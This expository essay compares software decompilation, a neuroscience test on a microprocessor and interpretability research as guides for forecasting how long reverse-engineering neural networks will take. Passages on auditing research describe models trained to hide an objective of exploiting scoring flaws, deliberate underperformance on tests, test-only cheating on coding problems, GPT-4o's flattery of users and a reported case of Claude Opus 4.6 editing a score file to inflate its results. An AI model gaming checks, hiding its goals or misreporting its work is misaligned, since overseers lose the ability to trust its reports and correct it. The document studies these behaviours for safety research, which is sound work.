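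Lewis made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months, a more than fourfold speed-up. That figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the script chose the easiest functions first. From the success rate so far, he estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could match about 79% of the game's functions. In a small trial, it also matched five of seven functions that a weaker model, Sonnet 4.5, had failed on.

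His estimate was about right for the first phase. According to *LLM-Assisted Decompilation Challenges*, the blogger knackers' summary of one of Lewis's later posts, the share of matched code rose quickly from 25% to 58%, then slowed, and reached about 75% only after he improved his tools. The summary calls the remaining obstacles fundamental limitations. But Latent Space's *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* (2026) dates the announcement of a complete match to 30 May 2026, less than six months after the post about unattended work.

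In that announcement, *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis credits both newer models and people. OpenAI's Codex 5.5 was the most effective model on the last ten functions, which were among the hardest, though he had found an earlier version of Codex disappointing. Four other volunteers also contributed significantly, especially to those ten, and he says the community mattered more than any model. This is one developer's account of one game, but it suggests that agents let a small group do in under two years what had taken dozens of people about as long. It also shows that an estimate of what AI can do on a well-defined task may be out of date within months.

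The unattended agents' matches were often hard to read, with awkward temporary variables and code that jumped from place to place. In an earlier post, which Willison (2025) quotes, Lewis had asked for simple C that a 1990s developer might plausibly have written. He concluded that "byte-perfect but ugly matches don't buy us much over the original assembly." He expects people to spend more of their time cleaning up and documenting what the models write.

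Another technique doesn't try to produce readable code. The tool N64: Recompiled rewrites each instruction in the binary as a line of C, which developers can then compile for a modern computer. *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled* gives the example of an instruction that adds 32 to a number, which becomes a line of C that does the same addition with no indication of its purpose. Android Authority reports that this technique can produce a working version of a game in days or weeks, but that mods and improvements are harder to make because people can't read the code. The *Dinosaur Planet* contributor, for example, needed to understand some of the game's core code before he could adapt it, and said he would never have got so far without the partial reconstruction.

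### What a full match leaves unexplained

Roseman worked extensively on *Ocarina of Time* without having finished the game. He says he didn't understand most of the context of the functions he matched, beyond knowing, for example, that one belonged to a chicken. He could still match them, because matching requires knowing what a function computes, not why the game needs it. He also warns that the published percentages cover only "one tiny little aspect of a project" and don't measure how well anyone has documented the code or understood the data.

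The projects are open about their unfinished naming and documentation. When the *Ocarina of Time* team announced its last match, it still had to rename and reorganise the code and write documentation. Three years later, the leader of the *Majora's Mask* project said that both games still needed plenty of documentation. The project page for *Super Mario 64* lists a full decompilation and, directly below it, naming and documentation "in progress". Lewis writes that many functions in *Snowboard Kids 2* still have names generated by software.

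Even so, a full match makes the program much easier to change. Within nine months of the *Super Mario 64* reconstruction, another group had the game running on ordinary computers, and fans later added new graphics and moved it to other consoles. Changes can still have unexpected effects. *Paper Mario* contains a very large function that draws boxes on the screen and, because of a counting mistake, uses more memory than it should. This did no harm in the original game because the space next to it happened to be unused. The volunteers already had C code that matched the function exactly, but they noticed the mistake only when they made a version in which code could move around and the game broke.

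### Why software is quicker than a network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah calls the comparison with software "quite a deep analogy". A network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor, and its internal activity to the contents of memory. He uses the analogy to argue that people might be able to understand a large network's behaviour on all possible inputs, even though there are far too many to check. An operating system also has too many possible inputs to check, but people can understand it because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input, as a network's weights are.

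The argument shows that the number of possible inputs doesn't make the task impossible, but it doesn't establish that the finite description has a readable form. Software has an advantage here that no network shares. A person wrote the game in C, so the volunteers know that a readable version existed and that a solution to each puzzle can be found. Olah explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that in training, developers go directly from an objective to a set of weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". He thinks any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, though he says he knows little about reverse-engineering ordinary software.

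Reverse engineers also make better guesses because people wrote the software. They are programmers themselves, so they can ask how a programmer would have solved a problem. Programs also tend to keep each quantity in its own place in memory, because that suits both programmers and the hardware. A network's neurons do not separate things this neatly. Olah's leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. An interpretability researcher therefore has to find the variables before working out what they mean, whereas a reverse engineer usually starts with them more or less separated.

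Neural networks also lack an exact check, because no compiler turns a readable description of a trained network back into the weights that training produced. Instead of comparing two files, a researcher has to run the description and the network on a sample of inputs, measure how closely they agree, and decide how close is close enough. In game decompilation, the exact check lets dozens of strangers work in parallel, or an agent work unattended, without anyone checking their reasoning. Functions in a game also have clear boundaries, so volunteers can replace them one at a time, whereas other parts of a network can take over when a researcher disables a component.

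Having every weight does not remove any of these difficulties. The times in the table are therefore best treated as a rough minimum for an effort of similar size on a network of similar complexity. They are poor evidence of how long such an effort would typically take. Large paid teams or better AI agents could shorten the work, but agents have done best on the part of the job that can be checked automatically.

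### Software on the four milestones

| Milestone | Status in 2026 | Entry in a table of durations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete readout | Reached as soon as someone copies the cartridge | Close to zero |
| Behavioural prediction | Reached for the games, since anyone can run a copy; reached for Samba one feature at a time | Close to zero for the games; weeks to 21 years for Samba |
| Mechanistic explanation | Reached for what each function computes in the four games; not reached for what all the code is for | 20 to 45 months on the first reading; nearly five years for *Ocarina of Time* on the second, censored at December 2024 |
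| Editing to order | Largely reached for *Super Mario 64*, with ports and mods; changes to *Paper Mario* still had unforeseen effects | Under three years for the first *Super Mario 64* port; censored if no surprises are allowed |

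## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

For decades biologists lacked complete measurements of the worm's nervous system, and they may also have lacked a method for turning measurements into an explanation. Nobody can separate these two causes from the history alone, because both were present at once. Researchers can separate them by recording everything in a system that people already understand and checking whether the usual methods recover the known answer. If the methods fail despite full access, missing data was not the only obstacle, and the lack of an adequate method could also hold up work on neural networks.

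### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. Transistors behave in simple, well-known ways, so the chip's wiring, unlike the worm's, was enough to build a working simulator, which could run real games.

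The simulated chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each, and the three games stood in for three behaviours of an animal. Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of recording.

Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. An arithmetic unit then combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to anything like this description.

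The researchers first forced transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This is the equivalent of damaging one brain cell at a time. They found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for only one, while 1,565 made no difference. No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call some of those 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors". They do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up.

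The other analyses also found real patterns:

| Analysis | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store values, invert signals or control registers | How the groups process information; the "types" are physically identical |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | None of the five examples is directly related to the pixel's brightness |
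| Looking for joint activity among 64 transistors | Very weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | What any of the transistors does |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | A link between two independent parts of the decoder; no effect of the accumulator on the registers in *Pitfall* |
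| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses those signals to compute |

None of this amounts to the engineers' description. Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods would not be enough to understand a brain, even with unlimited data.

One objection is that games are strange behaviours to study. A game uses almost every part of the chip at once, so damaging one part reveals little about what that part does. Jonas and Kording concede that the damage experiments would have meant more if the chip had been running a program that repeated a single arithmetic operation. They could have written such a program, but chose not to because biologists can't run custom code in a brain. They also simulated only the start of each game, without a player.

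An engineer with a working simulator would have fed in one instruction at a time and followed the signals instead of using these methods. Jonas and Kording describe their tools as "classic" ones taught to graduate students and accept that newer ones might do better. They add that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any.

Both objections are sound, so the result applies only to the methods that Jonas and Kording used. The objections weaken the result's relevance to neural networks more than to biology, because interpretability researchers can choose any input and change any internal value. But it is harder to know what to look for in a network than in a processor. An engineer knows that a processor needs an adder, whereas few people would have guessed that the modular-addition network used trigonometry.

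The study also separates predicting a system's behaviour from explaining its mechanism, two milestones that are not distinguished in the worm's history. The chip's wiring and the known behaviour of its parts were enough to predict what the chip would do, but the analyses still did not explain how it worked. Kording later signed the proposal to measure every neuron in the worm. That is compatible with the study's result, since the proposal's test of success is a lifelike simulation, which does not require a mechanistic explanation.

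### Programs planted in networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argued for testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, because researchers can observe and manipulate them perfectly. But an ordinary trained network has no known correct explanation to check the results against, so interpretability researchers have built networks that implement known programs. The compiler introduced in *Tracr* (2023) turns readable code into transformer weights.

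The resulting networks are unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights in these networks are zero and that the networks never store several features in the same neurons. A method might therefore succeed on them and fail on more realistic networks. To get closer to ordinary networks, Gupta and colleagues trained 86 new ones, each required to follow a known program internally.

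One of the programs reports what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. For the input *c, x, a*, the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. One part of the network has to mark each *x*, and a later part has to average the marks. During training, the researchers replace the first part's activity with its activity from a run on a different input, such as *x, x, a*. The output should then change to 1, 1, 2/3, as the program's output would after the same swap, and training penalises any difference. They also swap the activity of parts that should play no role, and penalise any change in the output.

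Because the planted program is known, researchers can use it to check methods that search for a circuit, a small set of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. Gupta and colleagues tried five such methods on 16 of the networks. The leading method, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that have little effect. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from an older method, subnetwork probing, about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods.

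These networks are too small to test sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity using only a few features at a time, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five language models. At locating the variable that a task depends on, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons. The best method required researchers to specify the variable in advance, which is like searching the chip for an adder.

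After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents circuits that had already been located and asked what each part did. They used 84 of the planted circuits, with 163 parts in all. The agent examined a part, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by changing the part's activity, with up to three attempts.

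The agents chose the correct role label out of five for 67% to 79% of the parts, depending on the underlying language model. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. Their written descriptions of the parts were weaker, scoring between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. They described the whole task correctly in 25% to 83% of cases, but this is poor evidence of reverse-engineering because an agent can often guess the task from examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without their procedure. It described the tasks equally well, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded the network in four.

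Khan and colleagues then tried their agent on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. The agent described eight parts correctly when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, it got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook activity that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. This is a single circuit, but it supports the worry in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

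*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) presents the newest of these benchmarks, an extension of the InterpBench collection. The paper uses 25 cases to develop a method that learns to find circuits and 16 to test it. According to the paper, no established method is known for obtaining a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### When several explanations pass the same test

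A unique circuit may not exist. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons and one output. With only 18 connections, it was small enough for them to list and test every possible circuit.

There is more than one way to compute this function. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

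$$(a \lor b)\land\lnot(a\land b)$$

Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is:

$$(a\land\lnot b)\lor(b\land\lnot a)$$

The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate checks in the first algorithm (*a* or *b*, *a* and *b*) give 1, while both in the second give 0. To understand how the network works, researchers need to know which intermediate values it computes.

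Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone. On average, each had about 536 valid readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each inside the network. A match counted only if swapping internal values changed the network's output exactly as it changed the algorithm's. They found matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places.

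The problem was worse in larger networks. As layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four functions.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. A network with two binary inputs also has only four basic cases on which explanations could disagree. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. Language models may be different, since they perform a huge number of tasks with the same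 weights. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but think someone would have to show that it does.

This ambiguity is harmless in reconstructed game code, because the competing versions compile to the same instructions. In the small networks, however, the competing explanations disagree about the steps of the computation itself. One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That would make mechanistic explanation easier to achieve, but a forecaster would have to say in advance that such an explanation counts.

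Separately trained networks can also differ from each other, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition showed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small networks that all learned, with 100% accuracy, to say whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. For a set *S* of internal units, let μ<sub>S</sub> be the success rate when researchers copy only those units' activity from another input to carry over the variable of interest. The circuit size is the smallest number of units that succeeds more than 90% of the time:

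$$M_{0.9}=\min\{|S| : \mu_S>0.9\}$$

The number of units was two in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so an explanation of one trained network may need revision to fit another.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Other researchers have trained a secret into an otherwise ordinary language model and asked people or software to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. They gave the model to four teams, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

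With only four teams, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The result also doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model, because at least one technique introduced in the study needs no such access. That technique prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when answering. However, in a similar contest, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

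People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

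With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings of a text for the model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess.

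Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder flagged features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as agents improve. Given how quickly newer models improved at decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, these success rates may soon be out of date.

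Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled more carefully for what a model reveals about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to give yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. A rule used between one and four of ten listed facts, for example whether logging was on and whether the estimated risk was above 70. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI system saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict 90 others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly:

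| Help besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affects the decision, was the only tool in the table that helped reliably. It helped more with identifying the facts that mattered than with predicting decisions, because the system still had to guess the thresholds. With four-fact rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%, while always giving the more common answer could score up to 60%. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, which added only another one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

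The system did no better with output from sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing than with the ten decisions alone, even though the rules were far simpler than anything an auditor would look for in practice. But it saw each tool's output only for the ten inputs it was given and could not choose new ones. This is much less than full access, so the failure is weaker evidence about method than the microprocessor study.

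### What the tests imply for the worm, the genome and software

Forecasters should give very little weight to the forty years spent on the worm when estimating how long it will take to predict a network's behaviour. The chip's simulator worked as soon as people had the wiring and knew how each part behaved, and a network's developers have the equivalent of both from the start.

For forecasts of mechanistic explanation, the slow biological cases should keep most of their weight. Full access to the chip did not produce an explanation of it, and looking inside language models has so far added little to what questioning them reveals. The planted circuits are the main evidence for reducing that weight, because AI agents with full access and methods designed for networks could identify the roles of most of the circuits' parts. The reduction should be small, because each circuit has only about two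 parts and the agents had already been told where to look.

Success on planted circuits is also weak support for using software as the reference class, because these networks, like compiled games, started from a readable program. The hidden-behaviour tests use much larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, but researchers know in advance only the behaviour they added. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow additions may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during ordinary training.

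None of the tests can show how long reverse-engineering would take a research field. If an agent stops without solving a task after writing 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), the field might still solve it, but that could take five years or fifty.

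## Interpretability's own record since 2015

Interpretability research is the only past case in which people have applied the methods in question to neural networks. Its weakness as a reference class is that it is a single, unfinished case.

The length of interpretability's record depends on the start date. Barez and colleagues trace the work back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn neurons that represented recognisable features. By 1992 other researchers were extracting simple rule-following machines from networks that process sequences. Studies of modern deep networks began around 2014, and Olah first used the field's present name in 2020. Nobody has yet explained a whole language model, so the case is censored at 40 years if counted from 1986, about 12 from 2014, or six from 2020. A start around 2015 seems fairest, because there were no large, capable networks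 to explain before the 2010s.

### From single neurons to circuits

Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, shows what activates a neuron in an image network. A program starts with noise and adjusts the pixels until the chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The researcher then guesses from the picture what the neuron detects. Some neurons seemed to detect definite things, such as whiskers. But Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that pictures that haven't been hand-picked are often too strange to match to a concept. Even a clear picture doesn't show what the network does with the neuron's output.

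In 2020 Olah and colleagues turned to that second question. They treated an image network as a set of features connected into circuits, where the weights between features form an algorithm people can follow. They traced particular circuits by hand and left most of the network unexplained.

Two years later, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Their explanation relies on attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name. Khan and colleagues put the circuit at 26 of the model's 144 heads. The explanation covers one kind of sentence and leaves out the model's other main components,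 the multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately.

In 2023 DeepMind researchers tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, to find out how it answers multiple-choice questions. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the researchers needed months of intensive work to find a group of components involved in the task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

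### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would give them better units of analysis than neurons, and by mid-2024 they were using them on models with billions of weights. Several companies trained autoencoders with millions of features, and some with tens of millions, but each autoencoder still captured only part of one model's activity.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In their tests, the autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns a weighted sum of the model's activity from labelled examples. The test favoured the probe because the researchers already knew what to look for and could label examples. But that is also true of many practical tasks, so the result is still evidence against the autoencoders'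 usefulness.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, also from 2025, uses features of this kind to reconstruct how a model reached a particular output. Researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. They found, for example, that a model's explanation of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. Gao thinks circuit tracing gives up some rigour to make it possible to study the largest models. Each graph covers only one prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to reach a general account.

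### How to score an explanation

Each of these results came with its own kind of evidence, so they are hard to compare. Gao describes two general tests.

One of them checks the descriptions of features. Suppose researchers label every feature in one layer, for example "active on words about sport". A person or another model reads only the labels and some text, and predicts how active each feature will be at each word. The researchers put these predictions into the network in place of the real activity and let it finish its calculation. If the labels are complete, the network should predict the next word as well as before. A simple way to express the result is

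$$\text{score}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where *L* is the network's average prediction error. If the error is normally 3.0, rises to 5.0 when the researchers remove the layer's information, and is 4.5 with the predicted activity, the labels score 25%. Labels can sound right and still score badly, because the network may depend on exactly how active a feature is.

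The other test checks a circuit by removing everything outside it. Researchers usually do this by replacing the activity of each outside part with its average. An average over sentences like the one about Mary and John still contains information those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that information itself. Averaging over all kinds of training text removes most of it.

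A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces activity inside the network with activity from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. An explanation fails if it has overlooked a distinction that the network uses.

Gao admits that the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". Researchers therefore use weaker measures, which he argues show steady progress. He compares this to AI development, where capabilities have improved rapidly even though nobody has a good definition of general intelligence. He also thinks researchers have little incentive to meet stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one looks no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier test.

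### Networks trained to be readable

Gao's best evidence comes from his own team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained language models with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple hand-written tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a set level.

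The remaining circuits were often small enough to draw on a whiteboard, and Gao says many take about a day to understand fully. They also passed the removal test when it used averages over all the training text, whereas the 2022 circuit had been tested only with averages from its own task. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* quotes the team's main comparison, that its circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those it found in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

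Gao and colleagues had to build new models to get these results. Such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and they think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a frontier model this way. They also found that making the weights sparser reduces what a model can do. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models, perhaps by tying a sparse model's activity to an ordinary model's on a narrow range of text.

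Gao concedes that even in the sparse models, neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by describing a test, run by a language model, of whether single weights make sense across all the training text instead of one task. According to the title, they do, but only in sparse models.

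### Reading a model's working memory

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts a model holds at a given moment but does not write down, rather than trying to trace a whole calculation.

For each word of a text, the model keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Let *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the list for word *t* at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in this list would alter the final layer's list for the same word and for every later word, and averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

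$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then multiplied the model's activity at layer ℓ by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and applied the model's last step, which turns numbers into words. The output is a ranked list of the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention a concept from how it uses that concept in one particular prompt.

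Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and partway through its layers the paper's method detects "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

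Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. When they removed its most active contents, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

Outside experts largely accepted the finding. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports that he reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. But he says the method finds only the variables a model uses, not the algorithm that computes them. A software reverse engineer in the same position could read many of a program's variables while it ran but hardly any of its instructions.

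The list of variables is also incomplete. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in the same commentary that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer. Gurnee and colleagues add that the method can name only concepts with a single entry in the model's vocabulary, that some of its lists make no sense to people, and that it finds little in the first third of the layers. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

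The finding led to a new way of changing a model. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks in terms of what it might say, teaching it what to say when asked to reflect should change how it behaves when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers to questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then tested it, without any such question, on tasks in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its work. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

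The training also worked on a second test, of deceptive role-play, but removing the patterns undid only part of the gain. Nanda liked the technique but noted that several other theories of how language models work could have suggested it. Still, this is a fairly clear case of researchers using knowledge of a model's internals to predict the effect of a change, then confirming part of the mechanism.

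### The quarrel over the track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing before the sparse models and the J-space, argued that new findings have repeatedly caused excitement but none has held up, so the returns after more than a decade are "roughly nonexistent". Besides feature visualisation, Chinchilla and sparse autoencoders, they cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most to another kind when they tested it on a different set of texts.

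Gao interprets the record from 2022 to 2025 as progress towards simpler and better-tested explanations. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Potts (2025) responds to the charge that the field has improved nothing. He points out that in 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for inspecting image networks to design one of the best classifiers of the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

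Each side defines the field to suit its case. The failure of saliency maps, which critics cite, is weak evidence about reverse-engineering because the maps relate a decision to the input and don't attempt to describe a mechanism. Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, and under that definition nearly every improvement in AI owes something to it. The participants also have a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks works on a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons without tracing circuits, and Gao is defending his own research programme.

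Potts largely agreed with the critics on safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix it.

That concession is now somewhat out of date. Anthropic reports that during its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file to make its results look better, and that the J-space contained "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. This supports the view that the edit was not an innocent mistake, though the edit was visible without any interpretability tool. Nanda expects that the method, much like sparse autoencoders, will be most useful for suggesting hypotheses to auditors, and that it will miss important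 things and raise false alarms.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that nobody has produced a complete account of a capable model, and that many early explanations failed on new inputs. But they go too far in treating those failures as a lack of progress. Critics used better tests to find the faults in saliency maps and the BERT neuron, and later work such as the sparse circuits had to pass stricter tests. The methods are improving, but forecasters can't tell from this record how far they are from full reverse-engineering.

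### What can be extrapolated

Interpretability has no common score like that of the protein-folding contest, and its best-known results differ in almost every respect:

| Year | Network | What researchers explained | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Image classifiers | What excites single neurons | Looking at the pictures |
| 2022 | GPT-2 small | How it picks a name in one kind of sentence | Replacing the rest with averages from that task |
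| 2023 | Chinchilla | Part of how it answers multiple-choice questions | Changing the format of the questions |
| 2025 | Sparse models built for the purpose | Several simple tasks | Replacing the rest with averages from all training text |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some concepts it uses while reasoning | Swapping one concept for another |

Circuit size is the closest thing interpretability has to a numerical time series, but the counts from different years aren't directly comparable. The 2022 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao says his team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, a roughly 280-fold reduction in three years. But the 2022 study counted a whole head even if the task used only a few of its channels, and the later study used models trained to have small circuits. The team's more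 careful comparison gives a factor of 16, but between sparse and ordinary models rather than between 2022 and 2025. Even a real trend towards smaller circuits could not continue, because a circuit can't shrink much below half a dozen parts.

A forecaster could instead look at how soon researchers can explain any part of a new model. GPT-2 was three years old when Wang and colleagues published their circuit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than a year old when Gurnee and colleagues published theirs. Some of the change is because the later work was done at Anthropic, which has full access to its own models. This measure also covers only partial results. Gao's suggested next goal for a full explanation is an "interpretable GPT-1", and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018.

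Like Samba's developers, researchers who want to fully explain current models have a moving target. Anthropic had already audited Opus 4.6 when the study of Sonnet 4.5 came out. The behaviour that needs explaining has changed too. Current models write out long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single decision can depend on thousands of runs of the network, whereas most methods examine one run. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

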